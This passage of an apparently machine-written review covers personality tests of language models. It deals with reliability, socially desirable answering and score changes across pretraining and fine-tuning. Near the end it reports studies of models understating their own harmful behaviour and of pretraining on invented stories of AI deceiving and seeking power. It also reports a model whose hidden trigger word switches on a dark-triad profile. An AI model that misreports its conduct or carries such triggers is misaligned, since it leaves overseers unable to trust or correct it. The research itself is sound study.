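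The way a questionnaire is presented can also distort a score. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the BFI with every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the statements, ten languages, five ways of labelling the answers and two answer orders, which gave 2,500 settings, all at temperature 0. The standard deviation across settings was 0.3 or 0.4 for each trait. When the researchers compared the average score for each option, such as a single language, with the average for the rest, only 7 of 135 differences were larger than 0.15.

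About 3% of the settings gave very different profiles. Nearly all of these were in Arabic or Chinese and used numbered answers in descending order, with 1 meaning "strongly agree". Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had trouble matching the numbers to their meanings in those languages. They also repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found no significant change, even though OpenAI updated the model in that time. They concluded that the reliability of the scores was satisfactory.

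Tosato, Helbling and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They used the BFI and a 27-statement test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, and told the models to answer as an assistant. In the main experiment, they presented the statements in 250 random orders, one by one in the same conversation, at temperature 0. Larger models answered more consistently than smaller ones, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

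Huang and colleagues' figure of about 0.3 is the spread of whole trait scores, while Tosato and colleagues' is the spread of answers to single statements. A model that answers "2" nine times out of ten and "3" the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that statement. If the eight neuroticism statements each varied this much, independently of the others, the trait score would have a standard deviation of only 0.3/√8, or about 0.11. Changing the order might shift several answers together, which would make the trait score vary more.

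Variation of this size matters when comparing two models that differ by a tenth of a point, but it would not turn a score of 2.0 into 3.0. Tosato and colleagues infer from their results that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. This is a large conclusion to draw from questionnaire answers, some of which moved by one step in a minority of runs. Some smaller models, however, varied far more.

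Their other experiments changed one condition at a time:

- **Wording.** They used 100 rewordings of each statement, which a Qwen model wrote and two of the researchers checked. Compared with reordering alone, this made answers more variable in models with at least 50 billion parameters but not in smaller ones.
- **Conversation history.** Keeping earlier questions and answers in view made the larger models more consistent and the smaller ones much less so. Only four models were in the larger group, in both this experiment and the one on wording.
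- **Reasoning.** Letting a model reason before it answered generally made its answers vary more between runs. The researchers think that the model finds a different justification each time and then follows it to a different answer.
- **Statements adapted to AI.** They replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers were about as variable as before, so the human wording of the originals is not the main source of the instability.

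The effect of reasoning is the most surprising of these, partly because many testers now use reasoning models and some ask for a justification with every answer. In several of the models, reasoning made answers less consistent between runs while raising the probability that the model assigned to the answer it gave. A confident answer in one run is therefore a poor guide to the answer in the next.

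Order effects disappear if each statement gets its own conversation, as in the study by Shao and colleagues, but response bias remains. Meyer and colleagues also tried reversing the answer scale for a whole questionnaire and still found that consistency depended on the keying. They suggest reversing the scale for only half of the statements, which might separate trait from bias without rewriting the statements. Nobody has tested this yet.

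Despite the instability, average neuroticism scores clearly fell as models got larger, while average scores on the other four traits rose. These averages were often outside the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that such extreme scores may explain some of the larger models' consistency, since answers already at the end of the scale have little room to vary. Either way, random answers would average close to 3, so they don't account for a large model's calm profile.

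### The case for validity

The strongest evidence that the scores measure a trait comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, including six base models.

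Testing validity requires scores that vary, because a correlation between two tests is meaningless if every respondent gets the same result. Serapio-García and colleagues created this variation with 50 short biographies, made up of remarks such as "I like to remodel homes". They told each model to match its answers to a biography, and they combined each biography with five introductions and five versions of the answer scale, giving 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent rated 419 statements from the 300-statement IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 scales of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. The researchers recorded the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write one.

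They then checked four things:

- **Reliability.** GPT-4o had alphas from 0.95 to 0.97 on the IPIP-NEO. PaLM 62B, a base model, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.
- **Convergent validity.** Two tests of the same trait should agree. The average correlation between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest post-trained PaLM model, but about zero for the Llama 2 base models.
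- **Discriminant validity.** Tests of different traits should agree less than tests of the same trait, and the researchers required an average gap of at least 0.40 between the correlations. The gap was 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o, but only 0.28 for GPT-3.5.
- **Criterion validity.** Scores should relate to other qualities as they do in people. In post-trained models, as in people, higher neuroticism went with more negative feeling and less positive feeling.

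Response bias does not easily explain the last result. A habit of choosing high numbers would raise the ratings of both negative and positive feelings, but in these models neuroticism was related to the two in opposite directions. The high alphas are also hard to attribute to bias alone, because bias cannot by itself produce high internal consistency on a balanced scale, and the 300-statement IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced.

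This result is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues, who used the same 300 statements and found almost no consistency on balanced scales, because the two studies compared different things. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models, each in its default state, and those models differed mainly in bias. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 versions of one model. If that model has a bias of +0.8 under every biography, the bias raises all its answers equally and does not affect the correlations between them, so the alpha can be 0.97 whether the bias is large or zero.

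Both sets of results can therefore be correct. A capable post-trained model can give coherent answers on behalf of many different people, even if default scores are not a sound basis for ranking models. The results from the 1,250 respondents cannot establish whether the model's own default score is valid, because the model had a biography to match for each one.

The number of respondents also overstates the independent evidence, since each biography appears 25 times with only the surrounding instructions changed. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the data unsuitable for a conventional factor analysis, which identifies statements whose answers vary together. When they ran one as an exploratory check, more than 72% of the statements grouped with the expected trait for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B. For Mixtral and the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the figure was below 45%.

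They also had four models write social media posts and compared the posts with the questionnaire scores. The trait scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the personality that separate software detected in the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the prompts told the models which traits to have, and how strongly, before either task. A model that follows those instructions in both tasks will produce a high correlation whatever its default profile is.

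## Whether models answer to look good

The usual default profile is calm, agreeable and conscientious, which is also how a job applicant would try to appear, because most people approve of these traits. A low neuroticism score could therefore come from socially desirable responding, which means answering in a way that looks good by common standards. People usually have a motive for doing this, but for a model the term need only mean that its answers lean towards what most people approve of.

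Some questionnaires for people check whether the respondent is answering to look good. The short Eysenck questionnaire in *The Personality Trap* (2026), for example, has a six-question "lie" scale. Such scales typically ask about small faults that nearly everyone has, so a person who denies them all is probably not answering honestly. The check works less well for a model, which may never have had the chance to commit those faults.

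### Showing more of the test at once

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for the effect by varying how easily a model could tell that it was taking a personality test. They sent a 100-statement IPIP questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 statements, with a new conversation for each batch. Larger batches made the test easier to recognize. The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials.

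| Trait | One statement at a time | Twenty at a time | Shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction most people prefer. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations, which would take a person from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it.

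The other models, all now old, shifted the same way. Going from one statement to ten moved Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by 0.18. Salecha and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the source of five randomly chosen statements. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Models that recognised the survey more often tended to shift more, but the link was loose, since Claude 3 Opus shifted much less than Llama 3.

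In a more direct test, GPT-4 was told that it was completing a Big Five survey. It then answered a single statement about as flatteringly as it answered a batch of five without being told, so the effect doesn't require a longer prompt. Changing the order of the statements, paraphrasing them or raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 made little difference.

GPT-4's shift depended on how the statements were keyed. It was 1.22 standard deviations with the standard mix of forward- and reverse-keyed statements, 1.15 when all were forward-keyed and 0.54 when all were reverse-keyed. A growing tendency to agree can't explain this pattern, because the shift for the standard mix would then fall between the other two, and it was larger than both. The reverse-keyed version relied on negations, which may have made it a somewhat different test.

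### Single statements are not a neutral baseline

GPT-4's one-at-a-time scores aren't necessarily more accurate than its other scores. Four of the five are within about 0.3 of the midpoint, and a model might also choose the middle option when it can't identify a statement's purpose or determine whether it applies to an AI. That would be enough to raise GPT-4's neuroticism score on single statements.

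O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, reports a similar experiment with health questionnaires, run in April 2025 on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. Each model had to imagine being a random member of the public and answer questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle, 100 times with each question in a separate request and 100 times with all the questions in one request. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more socially desirable when the questions came together.

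Answers to the whole form were often more realistic too, so a shift towards desirable answers can also make them more accurate. On the anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, the models averaged 13.0 to 15.8 with separate questions and 7.6 to 10.1 with the whole form, against a population average of about 3. Taken at face value, the separate answers describe a random member of the public as moderately to severely anxious. Lifestyle scores rose from about 60–64 with separate questions to 71–75 with the whole form, close to a human average of 73.9.

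O'Malley considers whether models choose middle answers when questions lack context, but this doesn't fit all the results. The two GPT-4o models reported very little drinking even when each question came alone, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire. A longer prompt might also push a model towards clinical language.

Most of the newer models that Shao and colleagues tested produced the flattering profile even when each statement came in a separate request, but the instruction to answer from stable tendencies may have been as strong a clue as the label in the GPT-4 experiment. How much format matters for the newest models is less clear, although *Beyond BFI* (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores shifted substantially when only the number of questions per prompt or the conversation history changed.

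### Pairing equally desirable statements

Another approach keeps the test recognisable but makes it harder for models to make themselves look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses a graded forced-choice questionnaire. The respondent sees two statements and indicates on a seven-point scale which is more accurate and by how much.

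To build it, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each IPIP statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements that measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18 points.

One pair sets "Respect others" against "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another sets "Worry about things" (2.70) against "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63). A respondent who wants to look good gains almost nothing by choosing one statement over the other.

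Scoring such answers takes some care. If the tester simply counted how often each trait won, every respondent would have the same total to divide among the traits, and nobody could score high on all five. Okada and colleagues instead estimated how well each statement fits a respondent's trait levels. If u is that fit, the answer to a pair depends on

(u_right − u_left)/√2.

Flattery that raises both u values by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged.

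The researchers measured desirable responding as an effect of instructions. They gave nine models 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. The models were three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model answered as each persona twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. It did this both on the paired questionnaire and on an ordinary rating scale with the same 60 statements. For each trait, the effect size was

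d = average shift between instructions / standard deviation of the shifts.

All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly towards the desirable end on the rating scale, but only four did on the paired questionnaire. Some models still shifted by more than a negligible amount.

The effect sizes aren't comparable with those for GPT-4 above because they are scaled differently. If every persona's score rose by between 0.2 and 0.4 points, d could be 3 or more even though the change was small. A large d means the instruction had a consistent effect, but not necessarily a large one in human terms.

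Scores from the paired format correlated less closely with the personas' assigned profiles than the rating-scale scores did, although most of the correlations were still at least 0.50. Some of this difference may arise because the paired format produced 30 answers instead of 60.

The study shows that recent models can fake a rating scale when told to, but it didn't test any of them without a persona. It therefore doesn't show how much desirable responding contributes to default profiles, such as the low neuroticism score of 2.11 that Sakai and colleagues measured for GPT-5 without telling it to fake.

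Even with a default condition, the format might not show whether a model is answering to look good. A respondent who really is calm, agreeable and conscientious would find that "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both fit, and would accurately answer "about the same". A respondent faking all three traits would choose the same answer. Matching the statements prevents flattery, but it also removes much of the evidence that someone is desirable all round.

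### Distortion or disposition

The Salecha and Okada teams both treat socially desirable answers as an error that hides a less flattering score. The opposing view is that a model trained to be patient, polite and helpful should describe itself that way, because it usually behaves that way. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports that Salecha and colleagues attribute the effect to the final stage of training, in which people choose the responses they prefer. That explanation is compatible with both views.

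Meyer and colleagues count desirable responding as part of the trait rather than as response bias, because it depends on a statement's content. This classification follows from how their equation divides up the answers, and it doesn't show that the preference for desirable answers affects anything the model does outside a questionnaire.

Deciding between the views requires evidence besides the questionnaire. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked the models to predict those rates. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On average, the 12 models understated their own harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points. Their estimates were also 15 points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about capable AI agents in general.

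That is good evidence of distortion, because the prediction could be checked against a measured rate. When the question asked which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, instead of asking for a rate, the average correlation with actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22, perhaps because a comparison makes denial harder. But these questions concern specific actions, and there is no equally direct way to count how often a model worries.

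The disposition view also needs evidence from behaviour, and so far there is little for the Big Five. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that Big Five scores didn't predict how 11 models behaved on tasks such as resisting social pressure, even within the same conversation.

A third possible explanation for a model's low neuroticism score, besides flattery or calmness, is that the model denies having feelings at all. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, one statement per request. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience, while those at the other end favoured socially desirable statements. Human ratings of the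 statements linked the dimension separately to inner experience and to social desirability, and the link with desirability was stronger.

The wording of the neuroticism statements makes this explanation plausible. Several of the reverse-keyed statements in Okada and colleagues' list are denials of a feeling, such as "Rarely get irritated" and "Seldom get mad". A system with no feelings could truthfully agree with both and disagree with "Often feel blue", which would give it a very low neuroticism score. Statements about having pleasant feelings, such as "I am relaxed most of the time", would help distinguish the explanations. A model that denies all feelings should reject them, while one that gives desirable answers should agree. High conscientiousness is harder to explain by denial or literal accuracy, since statements like "Pay attention to details" don't require feelings.

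### When the test is hard to recognise

If desirable responding distorts the score, the calm profile should weaken when the prompt gives no sign that personality is being measured, but if the calm is a disposition, it should remain. There is some evidence of weakening for values. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models avoid expressing less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly but express them in response to indirect prompts.

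In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked five personality traits for each of eight open-weight models, based on how likely the model was to produce particular replies. They used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns or online forums, each with five possible replies. Earlier ratings by 681 people had linked many of the replies to particular traits.

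The models could usually identify the trait behind a BFI statement, with an average accuracy score of 0.83 out of 1, but scored only 0.09 on the everyday replies. Trait rankings from the 44-statement BFI also had an average correlation of 0.77 with those from a ten-statement version, but only 0.26 with those from the replies. This weak correlation is evidence against a single disposition that appears everywhere. However, a ranking of five traits is a coarse measure, and a reply about someone else's dilemma may reflect what the model treats as good advice more than how it would describe itself.

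In a second test, Song and colleagues kept the questionnaire but reworded its items to disguise the traits. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The intended traits then explained 24% of the variation in BFI answers, down from 49%, and the share fell in all eight models. The models were therefore relying partly on obvious trait words. But answers can become less consistent without the average neuroticism score rising, and the disguise was only partial, since the accuracy score for recognising the traits fell from 0.85 to 0.68.

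A cleaner experiment would keep prompt length constant. O'Malley suggests surrounding the test questions with neutral filler and either stating or concealing the purpose of the test. For the default profile, the most relevant result would be the average neuroticism score of a current assistant with no persona. A rise towards 3, the midpoint of the scale, would be ambiguous, because the score could also drift there if the model's answers no longer depended on the content of the questions. To rule that out, the answers would still have to differ clearly between statements about being anxious and statements about being calm.

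## Comparisons across stages of training

Most of the tests described so far used finished assistants, so they can't show when in training the calm profile arose. The low neuroticism score could come from pretraining or from either part of post-training (supervised tuning on example answers, or preference training on comparisons between answers).

Comparing an assistant with its own base model keeps the pretraining text constant, so any difference between their scores must come from post-training or from the way the tester prompts the two versions. The comparison isolates the effect of post-training as a whole, but not of any one part of it. To separate the parts, researchers need the intermediate versions, or they have to train models themselves, changing one thing at a time.

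### How each stage could move a score

Faced with "I worry about things" and a rating scale, a base model has nobody in particular to answer for, so its answer depends on who seems to be speaking. A simple way to picture this is as a sum over possible speakers:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(answer | speaker, prompt)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to an anxious forum poster who would average 4 on neuroticism, 0.4 to an ordinary survey respondent who would average 3, and 0.3 to a composed professional who would average 1.5. Its expected score is 2.85. Pretraining affects both the scores and the probabilities. It determines how anxious each kind of speaker is and, if the prompt mentions an AI, what sort of speaker an AI is likely to be.

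Supervised tuning raises the probability of the replies in a set of example conversations. Those replies are mostly patient and orderly, so this stage could shift the weights towards the composed professional. If the weights became 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the score would fall to 1.85 even if the model still represented each speaker the same way. Some replies may also state that an AI has no feelings, which would lower the score in a different way.

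Preference training works on contrasts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, each prompt x comes with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and training increases the quantity

log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

Preference training uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. If both replies are equally calm, the pair contains little information about calmness. This training should therefore lower neuroticism only if the preferred replies are calmer than the rejected ones, or differ in some way that is associated with calmness. Salecha and colleagues attribute models' flattering answers to this stage, but they tested only finished assistants.

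### Six models before and after tuning

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The researchers ran each statement three times with every combination of three default system prompts and three temperatures, which gave 27 outputs.

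The tuned models were more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. There was no significant difference in extraversion or, more surprisingly, in conscientiousness.

Han and colleagues describe tuned models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, 1 lower in neuroticism and half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness than base models. This treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as if they were differences between the two groups' averages. The regression used a model's six scores to predict whether it was a base model or a tuned one, and the coefficients were 1.48 for openness, −1.20 for neuroticism and 0.74 for agreeableness.

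The coefficients for openness (1.48) and neuroticism (−1.20) are changes in the log-odds that a set of scores came from a tuned model. If two sets differ only in openness, by one standard deviation, the odds are e^1.48, or about 4.4, times as high for the more open set. An equal increase in neuroticism alone multiplies the odds by e^−1.20, or about 0.30.

A coefficient of 1.48 doesn't convert directly into a gap between average scores here, because the regression includes six overlapping scores and the base models' scores are more spread out. With a single trait, bell-shaped scores and the same spread in both groups, it would correspond to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers' chart of average scores shows the actual gaps, which have the same directions as the regression for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. It also shows higher self-regulation after tuning.

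The coefficient for conscientiousness, −0.61, is also hard to interpret because the same regression included self-regulation, which overlaps heavily with it. Average conscientiousness can rise even when its coefficient is near zero or negative.

The tuned models also appear to have given steadier answers on most traits, though it is unclear by how much. The paper's introduction reports that variability fell by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while the caption of the main chart reports a fall of 60–66% across traits in the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. Neither set of figures fits well with the separate test for agreeableness, which found no significant change in spread.

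In the tuned models, all five traits predicted self-regulation, whereas in the base models only conscientiousness and agreeableness did. Han and colleagues see this as a sign of a more consolidated personality. But the strongest predictor in the tuned models was extraversion, for which human studies give mixed results. Tuned models may have learned to give good answers on every measure, which would fit Zierahn and colleagues' finding that four of the five traits merge into one dimension.

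### The base-model problem

Base models often fail to follow a questionnaire's format, and random answers, which average about 3, can look like an ordinary human neuroticism score.

Suppose that a base model and its tuned version both average 2.0 on neuroticism when they respond to what a statement means. The base model does this only 30% of the time and otherwise answers at random, which averages 3.0, so its score is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.7. If tuning only makes the model respond to meaning every time, the score will fall to 2.0. A tester would record a drop of 0.7 points even though the average for meaning-based answers had not changed.

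The same process would also make scores vary less from run to run. Random answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the average of the BFI's eight neuroticism statements would have a standard deviation of 1.41/√8, or about 0.50, across runs. That is larger than any of the spreads that Sakai and colleagues measured for finished GPT models.

Han and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. Openness and agreeableness rose, neuroticism fell, and the scores became steadier and more closely related to one another. The Llama 2 base models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested had no readable profile, because their scores on two tests of the same trait were unrelated.

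Random answers can't explain the tuned models' calm profile. It is uncertain whether post-training created a preference for calm answers or revealed an existing one.

Base models can be scored in a way that doesn't depend on a correctly formatted reply. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which studied emotion concepts rather than traits, gave the same prompt to successive versions of a model and used two measures so that base models would not be penalized for ignoring the format. It also excluded reasoning models, because their answers could change due to the reasoning before the answer rather than the type of training.

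### A test made of everyday decisions

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) approached the format problem differently, using TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. It covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy.

The test items began as 71 statements from the BFI and a short Dark Triad questionnaire. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then combined each with five situations from a large database of everyday events. In one shortened example, a person who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends makes the walk less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers suit an extravert. Two psychology professionals judged whether the answers in a sample of 200 items were high or low on a trait, and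 were right 97.5% of the time.

The TRAIT score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the highest probability to one of the "high" answers, after averaging over two answer orders. The model doesn't have to write anything. Random choices would score about 50. TRAIT tests which course of action a model selects, often as advice to someone else, rather than how it describes itself.

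The researchers used it to follow one model through post-training. They compared the base model, Llama 2 7B, with Tülu 2, a version tuned on example answers, and with a further version also trained with DPO. The table shows scores averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

| Trait | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
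| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Extraversion | 55.1 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Agreeableness | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| Neuroticism | 33.9 | 20.2 | 22.0 |

Nearly all the change came from training on the example answers. Each version was built from the one before, so the design separates the effects of the two stages for this model and these training sets. It can't show what preference training would have done if it had come first, when there was more left to change.

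Agreeableness rose by 20 to 25 points under every prompt wording, but the result for neuroticism is much less consistent. Lee and colleagues highlight a fall of 16.5 points, which comes from the first wording. Neuroticism fell by only 0.6 points with the second wording and by 24.0 with the third. Most of this variation comes from the base model, whose neuroticism score ranged from 19.9 to 47.1.

Base-model scores also remain hard to interpret. Llama 2's base model scored 53 for agreeableness and 48 for psychopathy, both close to chance, and its psychopathy score fell to 13 after supervised tuning. The near-chance scores seem more likely to reflect frequent failures to process the questions than a moderately psychopathic personality. However, the base model's average scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism were already well away from 50, in the direction of the usual default profile.

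### Other model pairs

The same paper includes five base models that their own developers turned into assistants. Again, the scores are averages over the three prompt wordings.

| Model | Neuroticism, base | Neuroticism, tuned | Agreeableness, base | Agreeableness, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.9 | 38.9 | 53.2 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 35.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.7 | 35.8 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
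| OLMo 7B | 40.2 | 33.2 | 55.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 29.2 | 32.3 | 58.5 | 70.5 |

Neuroticism rose in four of the five pairs, the opposite of what the Tülu comparison suggests. The changes for Llama 2, OLMo and Gemma are smaller than the variation between prompt wordings in their base models, so they mean little. The increases for Mistral and Llama 3 appeared with all three wordings. (The two Mistral models have different version numbers, so they may not be an exact pair.)

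The Llama 3 and Mistral base models already chose calm and agreeable answers most of the time. After post-training, agreeableness rose by only 5 points in Llama 3 and fell slightly in Mistral, but it rose by at least 11 points in the three models that started closer to chance. We would expect this pattern if part of the apparent gain in agreeableness came from the models understanding the questions better.

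Preference training can also have a large effect. Zephyr, another assistant based on Mistral 7B, scored 23.1 for neuroticism after supervised tuning and 40.0 after DPO, and the increase was at least 11 points with every wording. DPO changed Zephyr's neuroticism score more than supervised tuning did, and in the unexpected direction.

This is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues, who also tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and found lower neuroticism in tuned models as a group. The openness results conflict too, with scores rising on the BFI but usually falling on TRAIT. The two tests may measure different things. A careful assistant may describe itself as original and imaginative, which is flattering, but still recommend the familiar option to a user. Similarly, one that describes itself as relaxed may advise people to take precautions, and that advice could be scored as anxious.

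Song and colleagues found a comparable split when they studied values in matched base and tuned models. Post-training changed which values the models favoured in replies to everyday questions, and the change was consistent across pairs. It often did not match the change on a standard values questionnaire. Post-training may therefore make models describe themselves as calmer without making their advice calmer.

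### What the training data contained

To find out why supervised tuning had so much effect on Tülu 2, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT and used it to label the tuning data. For each item, the classifier predicted which trait was most relevant and whether the text was high or low on that trait. On 120 IPIP statements that were not in its training data, it identified the trait 65% of the time and the level 94% of the time.

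For seven of the eight traits, the model's score moved in the same direction as the balance between high and low items in the example answers. For instance, more of the text was high in agreeableness than low, and the model's agreeableness score rose. The exception was narcissism, which fell sharply even though very slightly more of the text was high in it than low. In the preference data, preferred and rejected replies were almost evenly matched on every trait, which would explain why DPO changed so little.

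The imbalances in the data matched the direction of the score changes better than their size. Openness had by far the largest imbalance, with low items outnumbering high ones by 31 percentage points, but it fell by only 8 points with the first prompt wording. Psychopathy fell by 50 points with an imbalance of about a quarter of a percentage point. Lee and colleagues also compared averages over several models and datasets and found a correlation of 0.79 between the balance of the data and the change in scores. That correlation is based on only seven data points, because they dropped openness as an outlier.

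The researchers measured the make-up of existing datasets but did not change it and retrain the model, so the findings do not isolate the data as the cause. Retraining with anxious examples removed from the tuning data, or with more added, would test this directly.

### Temperament in one pair of models

In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) measured how ten small models behaved on structured tasks and used almost no questionnaires. The study scores "temperament" on four scales from 0 to 1. It included only one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with its tuned version.

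| Scale | What it measures | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | how much answers change with wording or context | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | how often the model drops its opinion under pressure | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sociality | attention to feelings and relationships without a request for it | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | how well answers hold up under difficult conditions | 0.54 | 0.95 |

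Resilience here refers to the quality of the output, not to low neuroticism, as the name might suggest. When Jeong made the tasks much more complex, the base model kept only 17% of its normal quality, compared with 94% for the tuned model. This is better evidence of a difference in ability than in composure.

The base model's apparent strengths have a similar explanation. It never gave up an opinion under pressure and had a perfect score on questions with a false premise, such as one that assumed Seoul was no longer South Korea's capital. Jeong suggests it resisted the false premises because it lacked the cooperative disposition needed to engage with them. The opinion test has the same weakness because software looked for reversals in the model's stated position, and a model that never states a clear position can't reverse one.

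Sociality hardly changed, so Jeong suggests that pretraining might determine it. Jeong describes this as a hypothesis from a single pair of models, and Llama 3.1 is a poor model for testing it. Its tuned version had the second-lowest sociality score of the nine tuned models, so post-training could not have added much social behaviour.

### Changing what pretraining says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the kind of experiment that comparisons between released models can't replace. They studied four base models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which differed only in what they had read about AI:

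- **Unfiltered.** This model had ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- **Filtered.** A blocklist removed about 9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI, and other web text took their place.
- **More misaligned AI.** About 1% of the text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' intentions.
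- **More aligned AI.** This model had a similar quantity of invented documents in which AI systems face the same choices and behave well.

The text affected some behaviour. When a prompt described the model as an AI and offered it a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with more stories of bad behaviour and 9% with more stories of good behaviour.

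The researchers gave all four models TRAIT, with each question addressed to an AI system, and found minimal differences on the Big Five. The filtered model's scores tended to be closest to chance, perhaps because its training data contained too little about AI to indicate how an AI would answer. The models differed more on the Dark Triad, where the model trained on more examples of good behaviour scored lower for Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model.

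This design isolates a cause because the researchers controlled the text and kept the rest of the training the same. It also reduces the base-model problem, since all four models were trained on multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining. Its main weakness is that each condition had only one training run, at a cost of roughly $35,000, so chance differences between runs could explain small effects.

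The result shows that a large change in the text about AI that a model is trained on can leave its Big Five scores almost unchanged, but it doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining. The invented documents were about power, deception and shutdown, not about worry or tidiness, and all the models were still trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary human writing. To test where low neuroticism comes from, an experiment would have to vary how much anxiety that ordinary writing expresses.

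Tice and colleagues then put the models through identical supervised tuning and DPO. This removed most of the personality differences that pretraining had produced, at least on the Dark Triad, where they had been clearest. The differences in misaligned choices were more persistent. Even when the prompt called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on more good examples.

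A model can also have a second, very different profile that appears only in response to a trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used TRAIT to test a model that had learned an invented word during midtraining, the last part of pretraining. Without the word, the model's Dark Triad scores were low. Putting the word in the same model's system prompt raised them almost to the top of the scale, increased neuroticism and extraversion, and reduced agreeableness and conscientiousness. A test with no persona would have found only the default profile, which is the one that appears without such a trigger.

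### Learning from characters in stories

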